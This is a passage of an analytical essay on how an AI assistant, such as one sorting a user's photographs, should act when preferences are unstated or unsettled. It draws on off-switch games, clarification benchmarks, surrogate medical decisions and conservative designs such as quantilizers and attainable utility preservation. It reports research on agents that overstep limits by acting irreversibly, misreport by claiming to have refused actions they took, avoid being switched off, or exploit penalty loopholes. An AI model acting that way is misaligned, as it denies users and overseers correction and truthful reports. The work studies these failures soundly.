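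Suppose she is rational, so that she lets the robot proceed exactly when *U* is at least 0. Waiting then has an expected value of

E[max(*U*, 0)],

while the better of the other two options is worth max(E[*U*], 0). The first is never smaller than the second, and it is larger whenever the robot thinks that *U* could be either positive or negative. The human blocks the bad actions and allows the good ones, which the robot could not manage alone.

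*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) works through Stuart Russell's example of an assistant, Rob, that is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking outright is worth 10 on average. If he asks first, there is a 60% chance that she approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. Even if the range is −10 to 90, so that Rob is 90% sure she wants the hotel, asking is still worth slightly more than booking outright (40.5 versus 40).

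Mara's photograph fits the same pattern. Keeping it is the baseline, with a value of 0. Deleting it has a value of 1 if it isn't worth keeping and −10 if it is, which averages to −4.5. Proposing to delete it has an average value of 0.5, the same value we found earlier for a perfect answer.

The result depends on the person judging well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch. A robot has less reason to wait for a person's decision the more certain it is about what she wants and the more mistakes she makes. If it is completely certain, it has reason to wait only if she never errs.

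The human may also know less than the machine. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that even when the human is perfectly rational, the best strategy for both sometimes has the machine avoid being switched off. Letting them exchange a limited amount of information can even make the machine defer less. An assistant should still tell the person what it knows, though this doesn't guarantee that it will leave the decision to her. If it has learned that a landscape shows the village where Mara's grandmother was born, it should say so when it asks Mara about the picture, because otherwise her answer will be about a different choice.

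### Neth's objections

Neth argues that a machine might not defer even if its designers made it uncertain, for two reasons. The first is that it might not value learning. The off-switch result resembles a 1967 theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, who proved that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case, or that use ranges of probabilities, sometimes prefer not to know. Exact updating is also too hard to compute in general, so a realistic machine should allow for the possibility that it will update badly.

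The second reason is that the human's signal might be misleading. Alice may deceive herself about wanting the hotel, or Rob may mishear her. Suppose each of her answers is wrong with probability *ε*. When Rob is 90% sure that she wants the hotel, asking is worth 40.5 − 41*ε*, so he does better to book without asking if *ε* exceeds about 1.2%. The more confident he is, the smaller the error rate needed to make asking the worse choice.

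Neth points out that Rob would still benefit from *hearing* Alice's answer if he could then do as he liked. With a 2% chance of error, he would listen and book the hotel whatever she said. Listening therefore differs from deferring, which means doing what she says. An assistant could ask Mara hundreds of questions and still give her no control over what it deletes.

One reply is that a machine should overrule an answer that is probably a slip. Neth agrees that this can be reasonable if the machine's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to keep people safe without anyone having to specify their values correctly, and specifying the right initial beliefs about those values is no easier. His argument is convincing against a guarantee, but it is less worrying for Mara's borderline photograph, because the assistant has no confident opinion that would lead it to overrule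 her. If asking is no trouble, following her answer is better than keeping the photograph without asking as long as her chance of error is below 1/11, or about 9%.

### When there is no preference to learn

Neth and Hadfield-Menell et al. both assume that the action has one value for the human, which she knows and the machine doesn't. This assumption fails if her preferences are incomplete. Suppose the landscape is already in Mara's album and the assistant proposes to replace it with the portrait. The change is worth 13*w* − 7, which is −1.8 when *w* is 0.4 and 0.8 when *w* is 0.6. An epistemicist can still apply the theorem. The portrait is better in 4 cases out of 13, by 0.4 on average, so proposing the change is worth about 0.12. But if Mara has no exact weight, her reply can't reveal a hidden value, and the 0.12 measures nothing. The reason to let her decide then has to be her authority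 over her own album.

Incomplete preferences can also weaken the machine's reason to defer. Benavoli and colleagues showed that a rational person looks error-prone when forced to choose between options she doesn't rank. So the assistant should let Mara answer "neither is better", and should not treat her reversals over the album as a reason to trust her less about other pictures.

The assistant's own decision rule can also keep it from asking. Caprice permits exactly those options that are best on at least one sharpening. On a sharpening where the threshold is 4.8, the best option is to keep the photograph without asking, and where it is 5.2, the best option is to delete it without asking. Asking first is 0.3 worse than the best option on both, so Caprice forbids it. Neth describes the same kind of aversion to information. Maximality would permit the question, and averaging would require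 it.

The mistake is applying Caprice too early. Williams designed his rules for people like Alpha, who have nothing left to find out, but the assistant doesn't yet know what Mara will say. Her answer is an ordinary future event, so the assistant can assign probabilities to what she might say. It should use those probabilities to decide whether to ask her, and turn to Caprice only if she can't answer or doesn't want to.

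### Do language models ask?

Experiments suggest that language models ask for clarification too rarely. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who was the president?" with no year. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models recognized 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When they simply had to answer, even those that asked most often sought clarification on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less.

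Many of those models called clear questions ambiguous, so the first figure overstates how well they could tell the difference. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were also old by 2026, but newer systems are similarly reluctant to ask. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) reports that leading models often acted too early on CAR-bench tasks that require resolving an ambiguity, and consistently succeeded on fewer than half of them. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes one test in which agents tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them, and another in which ten models asked too little, a problem that grew worse as conversations went on.

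*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative of these experiments for an assistant like Mara's. It used six versions of each of 48 computer tasks, in which the goal, the context or the restrictions were ambiguous or missing. Five models, including two versions of GPT-5.6, attempted every task in four *harnesses* (the software that manages a model's tools and memory). The harness mattered more than the model. Agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of the unclear runs in one harness and in 8.5–10.7% in the other three.

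With full instructions, the agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs. When the goal was missing, they succeeded in 12.5%, and the researchers estimate that full replies to the agents' questions would have raised this to 36.6%. When the restrictions were missing, the agents finished the work in 77.5% of runs but broke an unstated restriction each time. Replies would have raised their success only from zero to 3.2%, because the agents had hardly asked. The estimates are generous because they assume that an answered question is as good as complete instructions from the start. The scoring is also a little harsh, since it fails agents for breaking rules that nobody mentioned.

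Still, an agent notices a missing goal because it can't continue without one, whereas a missing restriction doesn't get in its way. If Mara would never delete the last picture of someone who has died, but has never said so, the assistant can sort all 10,000 photographs without running into anything that would prompt it to ask.

Agents that write research reports also tend to fill in what people leave out. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied 176 cases in which a researcher had to restate a question with more detail. The first version left out the scope in 45% of cases, a technical term in 37%, and the kind of answer wanted in 33%. When Wen and colleagues removed such details from test questions, three agents often went ahead even when they had noticed that something was missing. Their reports met the users' needs less well, but the citations were no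 less accurate, so a reader could miss that the agent had chosen the question.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models told to ask more questions either asked about everything or asked questions too vague to help. They trained a small model by rewarding each question according to how much the user's reply raised the probability of the correct answer, with a separate reward for asking only when the request was ambiguous. It did better than the strongest rival method on three tests.

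This method needs a correct answer to train on, and all these tests assume that the user has one in mind. They measure whether a model asks when it lacks information the user has, not whether it asks when the user's own standards have a gap. Mara can say at once which year she meant, but she may have no answer if the assistant asks which picture is better. It would be more useful to ask what she wants the album to be for.

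A model can also sound undecided about a hard choice while reliably picking the same option. In research described by Harvard's Ash Center, models voiced moral anguish over dilemmas and then chose very consistently, whereas undecided people in earlier studies had chosen roughly at random. The researchers call this "shedding crocodile tears". Consistency prevents the harmful swaps that random choices can cause, but a user who reads careful hesitation may not realize that the model would have given everybody the same answer.

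### What developers tell their models

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 says Claude should interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally" and attend to standards the user hasn't stated. It also says that stopping to wait for an answer can waste a lot of time on a long task, so Claude should look for ways to ask someone a question, or to make its choices "clear and reversible", while it keeps working. Claude should be especially careful before doing anything destructive.

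The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models to weigh the harm a wrong assumption would do against the burden of interrupting the user. If an instruction is "mostly clear", the model should usually proceed and state its assumptions. If a wrong assumption would do significant harm, it should ask first. This is the comparison between 0.3 and 0.5 without the numbers, and it gives sensible results for Mara's snapshots.

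Neither passage distinguishes between a user who hasn't said what she wants and one who hasn't decided. Stating an assumption works well for the first user because she can correct it. The second may just accept it. People sometimes form a preference while answering a question, so the assistant's guess could become her standard.

The constitution also has a rule for its own gaps. Where the text needs interpreting, Claude should choose the reading that makes the document "the most coherent version of itself", judged by the text, Anthropic's explanations of its reasoning, its views on particular cases, and Claude's understanding of Anthropic's broader intentions. The rule is close to Dworkin's advice to judges and has the same weakness, which is that two readings may fit all of this evidence equally well.

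### When the person can't answer

The niece clearing her late aunt's house can't ask her aunt what she wanted. Doctors face the same problem with unconscious patients, and usually turn to a relative, who is supposed to say what the patient would have chosen. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies that tested how well this works. Patients said which treatments they would want in imagined situations, and their relatives or other representatives tried to predict the answers. The predictions were right 68% of the time. Representatives chosen by the patients did no better than those assigned by law, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

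Some of the errors may come from patients changing their minds. A 2014 review by Catherine Auriemma and colleagues found that, in most of the studies with enough data, more than 70% of patients' preferences stayed the same over time. But a sizeable minority changed, and relatives can't reliably predict an answer that the patient would not repeat. Angela Fagerlin and colleagues found in 2001 that relatives also make errors because they tend to project their own wishes onto the patient.

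A simple statistical rule based on what most people want can predict a patient's wishes about as accurately as representatives do. When Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler tested one in 2007, both were right about 78% of the time. Annette Rid and Wendler later proposed a *patient preference predictor*, which would use facts such as a patient's age and religion. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues suggested training a language model on a patient's own messages and medical records, so that its predictions would be based on that person's values instead of those of similar people.

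If these systems become more accurate than relatives, an epistemicist has good reason to use them where the patient had a settled view, but they don't help in the same way where the patient had none. A relative who fills such a gap is making a decision rather than a prediction, and her right to make it depends on whether the patient gave her the authority. People differ about how much authority to give. In a 1992 study by Ashwini Sehgal and colleagues, 39% of 150 dialysis patients wanted doctors and relatives to follow their written instructions with no leeway, while 31% would have given them complete leeway to override those instructions. A predictor can't replace the people this second group would trust to decide, although it might give them useful advice.

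Suppose Mara is in hospital and the assistant asks her sister about the photograph with *Q* = 5 and *M* = 5. If the sister is right 68% of the time and says "delete", there is a 32% chance that Mara would want it. Deleting it has an expected loss of 3.2, against 0.68 for keeping it. The assistant should therefore keep the photograph whatever the sister says, so her prediction isn't worth asking for. This would change if Mara had told her sister to sort the pictures as she saw fit, because the assistant would then be asking for a decision rather than a prediction.

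### Judges who may not refuse

The assistant can wait for Mara to come home, but a court has two parties in front of it who need a ruling. In revolutionary France, an act of 1790 told judges to ask the legislature whenever they thought a law needed interpreting. Under Article 4 of the Civil Code of 1804, by contrast, a judge who refuses to rule on the pretext that the law is silent, obscure or insufficient can be prosecuted for denial of justice. Article 5 bars judges from laying down general rules when they decide a case.

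The Swiss Civil Code of 1907 also calls for a ruling, but it specifies how to reach one. Under Article 1, a judge who finds no provision in the code applies customary law. If there is none, the judge decides by the rule that he or she would make as a legislator, guided by accepted scholarship and earlier decisions. The French text, which refers to a "pretext", is compatible with Dworkin's view that the law always has an answer. The Swiss text is explicit that the law may not have one, as Hart also held, and it requires the judge to make an answer that would suit other cases too.

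Refusing to rule would have left the person who brought the case with nothing, so it would not have been neutral. An assistant is in a similar position when a deadline makes waiting a decision. If the printer needs Mara's album by noon and she can't be reached, leaving a space empty also decides how the album will look. The Swiss rule is a better guide here than a coin, provided that the assistant asks what rule Mara would probably accept for such cases rather than what rule it would make itself. Unlike someone bound by the judge's ruling, Mara can overrule the assistant's decision when she gets home, so the assistant should tell her that it made one.

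## Choosing conservatively

If Mara's album goes to the printer at noon and nobody can reach her, the assistant has to do something. It can make a *conservative choice*, which means choosing an option because it is acceptable, reversible or least bad whichever way the gap might be filled. At least four different rules fit that description:

- The *every-sharpening rule* chooses an option that is acceptable on every admissible sharpening.
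- The *worst-loss rule* chooses the option whose worst result is least bad.
- The *undo rule* chooses an option that someone can reverse later.
- The *precedent rule* does only what the person has approved in similar cases.

For the photograph with *Q* = 5 and *M* = 5, keeping is wrong if Mara's threshold is above 5, and deleting is wrong if it isn't, so the every-sharpening rule supports neither. The worst-loss rule requires keeping the photograph, because wrongly keeping it loses 1 and wrongly deleting it loses 10. The undo rule also requires keeping it, since Mara can delete it later. The precedent rule gives no answer, because she has never judged a photograph scoring between 4.5 and 5.5.

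A third option can satisfy the every-sharpening rule. Suppose the assistant can move the photograph to an archive, out of Mara's way but not lost, and that this loses 0.2 whether or not the photograph is worth keeping. Mara might find that loss acceptable in both cases. The every-sharpening rule would then permit the archive, because it requires only an option that is good enough on every sharpening. Caprice would forbid it, because on each sharpening either keeping or deleting is better.

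The worst-loss rule can be read in two ways, which give different results for the last place in the album. The landscape's lowest score is 4.8, the portrait's is 4.4, and the plain photograph always scores 5. If the assistant compares lowest scores, it chooses the plain photograph, even though a coin toss between the other two has an expected score of at least 5.2. It could instead work out how far each picture could fall short of the best one available and choose the one with the smallest maximum shortfall, a method called *minimax regret*. The landscape falls short by at most 0.8, the plain photograph by 1.2 and the portrait by 1.8, so the assistant would choose the landscape.

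The precedent rule can be too strict or too lax. Under Mara's standard, the fine drone photograph clearly stays, but a strict precedent rule would send it back to her because none of her 200 judgements involved a picture taken from the air. A precedent rule based on appearance would keep the machine-made picture of her grandmother's party, even though that picture falls in a gap in her standard.

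### A picture with no safe default

Keeping is the cautious choice for most of Mara's photographs only because wrongly deleting one is much worse than wrongly keeping one. Suppose one picture shows her friend Ana in hospital, and Ana has asked for it to be destroyed. Mara hasn't decided whether her own memories of that week outweigh the request. If they don't, keeping the picture wrongs Ana and loses 10, and if they do, deleting it also loses 10. The worst possible loss is the same either way, so the worst-loss rule doesn't favor either choice.

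Keeping the picture is reversible only until a visitor sees it, although the undo rule seems to favour keeping it because the assistant can delete it next week. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three conditions for fully undoing an AI agent's action. There must be a complete record of the earlier state, the person the agent works for must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A recycle bin can satisfy all three for an ordinary snapshot, but once Ana's picture has reached Mara's cousins, the third condition fails even if there is a backup.

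Restoring an earlier state can also do new damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file erased legitimate changes that someone else had made since. If Mara has spent the week writing captions, restoring last week's album would delete them.

The assistant could lock Ana's picture away where nobody can open it without Mara. This prevents the most serious harm while Mara decides, but it is unacceptable on some sharpenings, because Ana asked for the picture to be destroyed.

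Whichever rule the assistant follows, it has to apply the rule before it acts. *AgentAbstain* describes agents that took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. A check on the assistant's final message would miss this, so the software that carries out deletions needs its own check.

### When is waiting worthwhile?

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analyzed the value of keeping an option open in decisions such as whether to develop wild land. Development is irreversible, but preserved land can still be developed. If people may later learn how much the land is worth to them in its natural state, preserving it now has an additional value, which economists call *quasi-option value*.

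The same reasoning applies to a photograph that always scores 4.55. If all thresholds from 4.5 to 5.5 are equally likely, it has a 5% chance of being worth keeping. Suppose Mara will look through the undecided photographs next month anyway. Of the loss of 1 from wrongly keeping a photograph, 0.1 falls in this first month and 0.9 afterwards. The expected losses are:

- deleting it now: 0.05 × 10 = 0.5
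- keeping it for good: 0.95 × 1 = 0.95
- keeping it for a month, after which Mara settles the matter: 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095
- keeping it for a month, after which nothing has changed and the assistant deletes it: 0.095 + 0.5 = 0.595

Waiting is the best option if Mara will settle the matter and worse than deleting at once if she won't. If *c* is the chance that she will, waiting has an expected loss of 0.095 + 0.5(1 − *c*), which is below the 0.5 from deleting at once only when *c* is more than 19%. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) defines quasi-option value as the value of learning given that we preserve the thing in question. Here that is 0.595 − 0.095, or 0.5. The net benefit of waiting is smaller, at 0.405, because the month's delay adds a loss of 0.095.

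Uncertainty and irreversibility are therefore not enough to justify waiting. There must also be a chance to learn more, as the OECD points out in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis.

The kind of gap determines what counts as learning. If Mara doesn't know where she took a picture, she may find out from an old diary. If she knows everything relevant and her standard is unsettled, a diary won't help, but she may still make up her mind. For a constructivist, the calculation then works as before. An epistemicist has less reason to wait, because epistemicists distrust Mara's answers so close to the threshold.

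The niece clearing her late aunt's house, by contrast, can't wait for her aunt to make up her mind. Storing the furniture for a year makes sense only if a letter may turn up or someone else has the authority to decide. Otherwise she pays for a year's storage and then faces the same choice.

### Quantilizers

AI researchers have designed machines to follow versions of these rules, usually because they feared that a machine's stated goal would leave out something people care about. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market but doesn't include avoiding a crash. The announcement introduces the *quantilizer*, a design proposed by Jessica Taylor that limits how hard a machine pursues its goal.

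A quantilizer starts from a *base distribution*, such as the range of things a person might do in its place. It ranks those actions by how well they serve the stated goal, and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so for any harm that the goal leaves out,

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (expected harm from the base distribution) / *q*.

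Suppose the assistant has 100 album pages of the kind Mara might make herself. Some have a fault that the scores don't measure, such as placing two cousins who no longer speak side by side. The loss from this fault averages 0.2 across the 100 pages, for a total of 20. If the assistant picks at random from the ten highest-scoring pages, its expected loss is at most 2. If it always takes the highest-scoring page, it could lose as much as 20, because that page might account for the whole total.

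The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. A later blog post, *when to use quantilization*, explains that people may forget to mention some possible failures, but not mistakes they often make themselves. If Mara's own pages often upset her cousins, imitating her gives them little protection.

Later work supports limiting optimization but also identifies a drawback. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes an imperfect goal will cause a catastrophe unless the goal contains an astronomical amount of information. An agent that pursues the same goal less strongly, staying near a reference distribution, can still do better than one that ignores the goal. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that quantilizers probably won't be worth using, because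 they restrict an agent's planning everywhere, even where full optimization would be harmless. These conclusions are compatible, since a method can improve on human performance and still be too weak for a developer to choose.

Developers of language models use a related restraint. When they train a model with rewards, they penalize it for moving too far from a *base model* that has learned to predict human text. The penalty is usually based on the *KL divergence*, which is high when the new model often does things the base model would almost never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this fails in new situations. When an imitator such as the base model has never seen a situation, it can't rule out many actions that the people it imitates would never take, so an agent can take one of them with little penalty. They proved this for an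 idealized imitator and found a similar effect, bad but not catastrophic, when they trained an agent with a real language model as the base model.

This is a serious problem for the precedent rule, because open texture appears in exactly these new situations. Nothing in Mara's 200 judgements rules out pictures of events that nobody photographed. An assistant rewarded for attractive albums could fill hers with invented parties and still stay close to a model of what she has approved. Cohen and colleagues suggest replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do", using an imitator that asks for help when uncertain.

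### Attainable utility preservation

The undo rule has a mathematical version that doesn't need a list of things to protect. In Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli's *Conservative Agency* (2019), an agent has its main goal and a set of *auxiliary goals*, which may be chosen at random. Let *V*<sub>*i*</sub>(*a*) be how well the agent could still achieve auxiliary goal *i* after action *a*. The penalty for the action is

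Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*V*<sub>*i*</sub>(*a*) − *V*<sub>*i*</sub>(do nothing)|,

and the agent maximizes

*R*(*a*) − λ × penalty(*a*) / scale,

where *R*(*a*) is the ordinary reward, λ sets how cautious the agent is, and the scale is usually the sum of all the *V*<sub>*i*</sub>(do nothing). The method is called *attainable utility preservation*.

The idea is that breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, probably including the one the designers intended. Turner and colleagues tested this in simple grid worlds. In one, the agent had to reach a square without getting a crate permanently stuck in a corner. As few as five random auxiliary goals produced cautious behaviour. But when λ was above 1, the agent never reached its goal, because doing so would have ended its ability to achieve anything else.

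For Mara's assistant, the auxiliary goals might be making a calendar, a slide show or a family tree. Deleting a photograph affects any of these projects that could use it, so the assistant would hesitate even if it didn't know which project Mara might take up. It would hesitate just as much over a picture of a car park that suited as many random projects.

The level of caution can also be adjusted automatically. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, raise λ after a bad outcome and lower it after a good one, and in their tests the rate of violations came close to their target. The method requires someone to judge whether each action was a mistake, which may be impossible in a real gap. For example, nobody can tell whether deleting a photograph with *Q* = 5 and *M* = 5 was an error.

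*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends the method and adds a requirement that the agent be honest. Because a true message can still omit something crucial, the design is also meant to prevent irreversible actions that the human hasn't explicitly approved.

### Pessimistic agents

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, turned the worst-loss rule into a design for an agent. The agent has many models of how the world might work. It takes the most probable ones until together they account for more than a fraction β of its belief, and then follows the plan π that achieves

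max<sub>π</sub> min<sub>ν</sub> *V*<sub>ν</sub>(π),

where ν ranges over those models and *V*<sub>ν</sub>(π) is the value of the plan if model ν is true. In other words, it picks the plan with the best worst case, ignoring only the least likely models.

If the models were rival accounts of Mara's standard, β would determine how unlikely an account must be for the assistant to ignore it. Suppose the assistant is 96% sure that a photograph isn't worth keeping. With β at 0.95, it considers only that possibility and deletes the photograph. With β at 0.97, it also considers the 4% chance that the photograph is worth keeping, so it keeps it to avoid a possible loss of 10. The expected loss is 0.96 from keeping the photograph and 0.4 from deleting it, so the more pessimistic assistant does worse on average. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 experiment in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

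Pessimism discourages the agent from trying anything new, so the agent sometimes hands control to a *mentor*, who may be a human. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor while needing the mentor less and less. They also proved that, for any event in a chosen class, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it. This holds even if nobody has thought to forbid the event. However, the calculations are intractable.

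Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, found a simpler design. Their agent's real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but it believes that a reward of −*L* is possible, where *L* is large. Once it is used to high rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and much to lose. If its expected reward falls too low, a mentor takes over. The agent's own planning will never cause an event before a mentor does, as long as

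*L* ≥ 2<sup>*K* + *C*</sup>,

where *K* is the length of the shortest program that recognizes the event and *C* is a constant. Each additional bit in that program doubles the loss the agent has to fear.

This would help with restrictions that Mara has never stated. If she has never deleted the last picture of someone who has died, and a short program could recognize that event, the agent would not be the first to do it. But the design doesn't distinguish harmful from harmless novelty, so the agent might also hand over the decision about the first drone photograph. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge this and add that the ideal agent isn't computable and might create a successor without the same restraint.

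Other recent work looks for practical versions. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) has a language model produce several answers and lowers the scores of those that look unusual before choosing one. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes an agent that acts alone in familiar situations and asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar ones. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor but can decline to act when a situation looks unfamiliar. Plaut proves that this approach cannot work well if every situation is far from what the agent knows, because the agent then has no safe way to find out which actions are beneficial.

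All these designs make an agent cautious about what is new. The photograph with *Q* = 5 and *M* = 5 is ordinary, so an agent that looks only for novelty would have no reason to hesitate over it.

### Is it wrong to risk a borderline wrong?

Caution can also be a moral requirement. If it would be wrong to bring something about, it seems wrong to risk it. A hunter who sees movement in the bushes shouldn't shoot if it might be a person. Williams calls this idea *moral safety* and considers extending it from risk to indeterminacy, so that it would also be wrong to do anything that leaves it indeterminate whether you have brought about the wrong outcome. He notes that Roy Sorensen discussed the issue in 1991 in connection with abortion, where it may be vague whether a fetus is a person.

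An epistemicist can easily extend the hunter example to borderline cases. On this view, there is a fact about whether the borderline case is a person, and someone who acts without knowing it takes a risk, as the hunter does. If there is no such fact, nobody will ever discover that the act was wrong, so the usual reason against taking risks does not apply.

The extended principle is also too demanding. Suppose you promised to bring someone something blue and have only a greenish-blue fork and a red knife. Bringing the knife clearly breaks the promise, and bringing the fork is a borderline case of breaking it. The principle forbids both, yet you should obviously bring the fork. In the party election example, voting for Fred is a borderline case of breaking a promise. But if you made no promise, you ought to vote for Fred, so voting for Mary is borderline wrong too, and the principle forbids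 both votes. Williams rejects views that forbid every option, because nobody can follow the advice to do neither.

Part of the argument survives in Williams's view that a good person prefers a clearly permissible option, such as a blue spoon, to a doubtful one. He compares someone who acts on a groundless judgement to an unreliable coffee machine, which is faulty even when it makes great coffee. If every option is doubtful, the best anyone can do is choose the right one unreliably.

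This is a moral reason to follow the every-sharpening rule, but only where that rule finds an acceptable option. For example, keeping the wedding picture of the car park doesn't break Mara's promise to her sister on any reading and loses at most 1, so the assistant should keep it. Moral safety doesn't help in this way with the picture of Ana.

### Objections to caution

One objection is that doing nothing is also a choice. If Mara's disk is full, keeping borderline photographs may prevent her camera from saving new ones, and she could lose a picture of her son's wedding to preserve a blurred snapshot. The worst-loss rule can account for this by counting the losses from inaction. This is harder to handle with the undo rule, because a missed opportunity is irreversible too. The undo rule works best when the assistant considers which consequences someone could reverse, not just which commands.

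Another objection is that caution favours the status quo without any argument for it. Turner and colleagues found that an agent's behaviour depended heavily on which state it compared its effects with. When they used the starting state, the agent stopped a moving pallet from reaching a person, because the pallet's movement counted as a change. When they used the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted, it rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward and then put the vase back to be destroyed. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoided both problems, but the agent still counts whatever happens without it as acceptable.

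Mara hired the assistant because she does *not* want her collection left as it is, so the assistant needs a reason to keep a borderline photograph other than that it is already there. The difference between losing 1 and losing 10 is such a reason. If the photograph were in the recycle bin on the day it empties, the same losses would be a reason to take it out, so the argument doesn't depend on where the photograph started.

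A more damaging objection is that many cautious choices can add up to something the person would reject. If Mara's photographs are spread evenly over the chart of *Q* and *M*, about 3,250 are undecided. The worst-loss rule keeps them all, even one with only a 1% chance of being worth keeping. With the 3,375 that clearly stay, Mara ends up with 6,625 photographs, about a quarter of which are probably not worth keeping. The total harm may also be greater than the harm of keeping each unwanted photograph added up, since the clutter might make her stop looking at the collection altogether.

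Every admissible sharpening rules out keeping all the undecided photographs. For example, a sharp picture with *Q* = 8 and *M* = 0.5 and a blurred one with *Q* = 0.5 and *M* = 8 each score 5.0 at one end of Mara's range of weights and 3.5 at the other, so both are undecided. But their scores always add up to 8.5, so at every weight at least one is below 4.5. It is therefore determinately true that at least one of the two should go, but indeterminate which.

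The remedy is to judge the policy as a whole. If the losses simply add up, keeping all 3,250 undecided photographs has an expected loss of about 1,625, compared with 650 for archiving them. Archiving also leaves Mara with a collection she can enjoy. The assistant could also limit how many undecided photographs it keeps before asking her for a general policy.

Finally, it is vague what counts as cautious. Sufi reviewed how reversible 148 software actions were, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. He agreed with Waghmare and Sufi's own labels on only 75 of the actions and rated 67 as harder to reverse. This doesn't measure how far independent people disagree, but some of the differences came from a real question about whether to count every notification that an action might send. The values of *q*, λ and β are equally open to dispute, and being cautious about how cautious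 to be could stop an agent from acting at all.

A person's caution can be vague and still be enough to settle a decision. Mara may have no exact view of how much worse it is to lose a good photograph than to keep a bad one. If any ratio from 5 to 20 fits her attitude, keeping the photograph with *Q* = 5 and *M* = 5 has the lower expected loss at every ratio in that range. Among photographs whose score doesn't depend on the weight, the exact ratio affects the decision only for those scoring between about 4.55 and 4.67.
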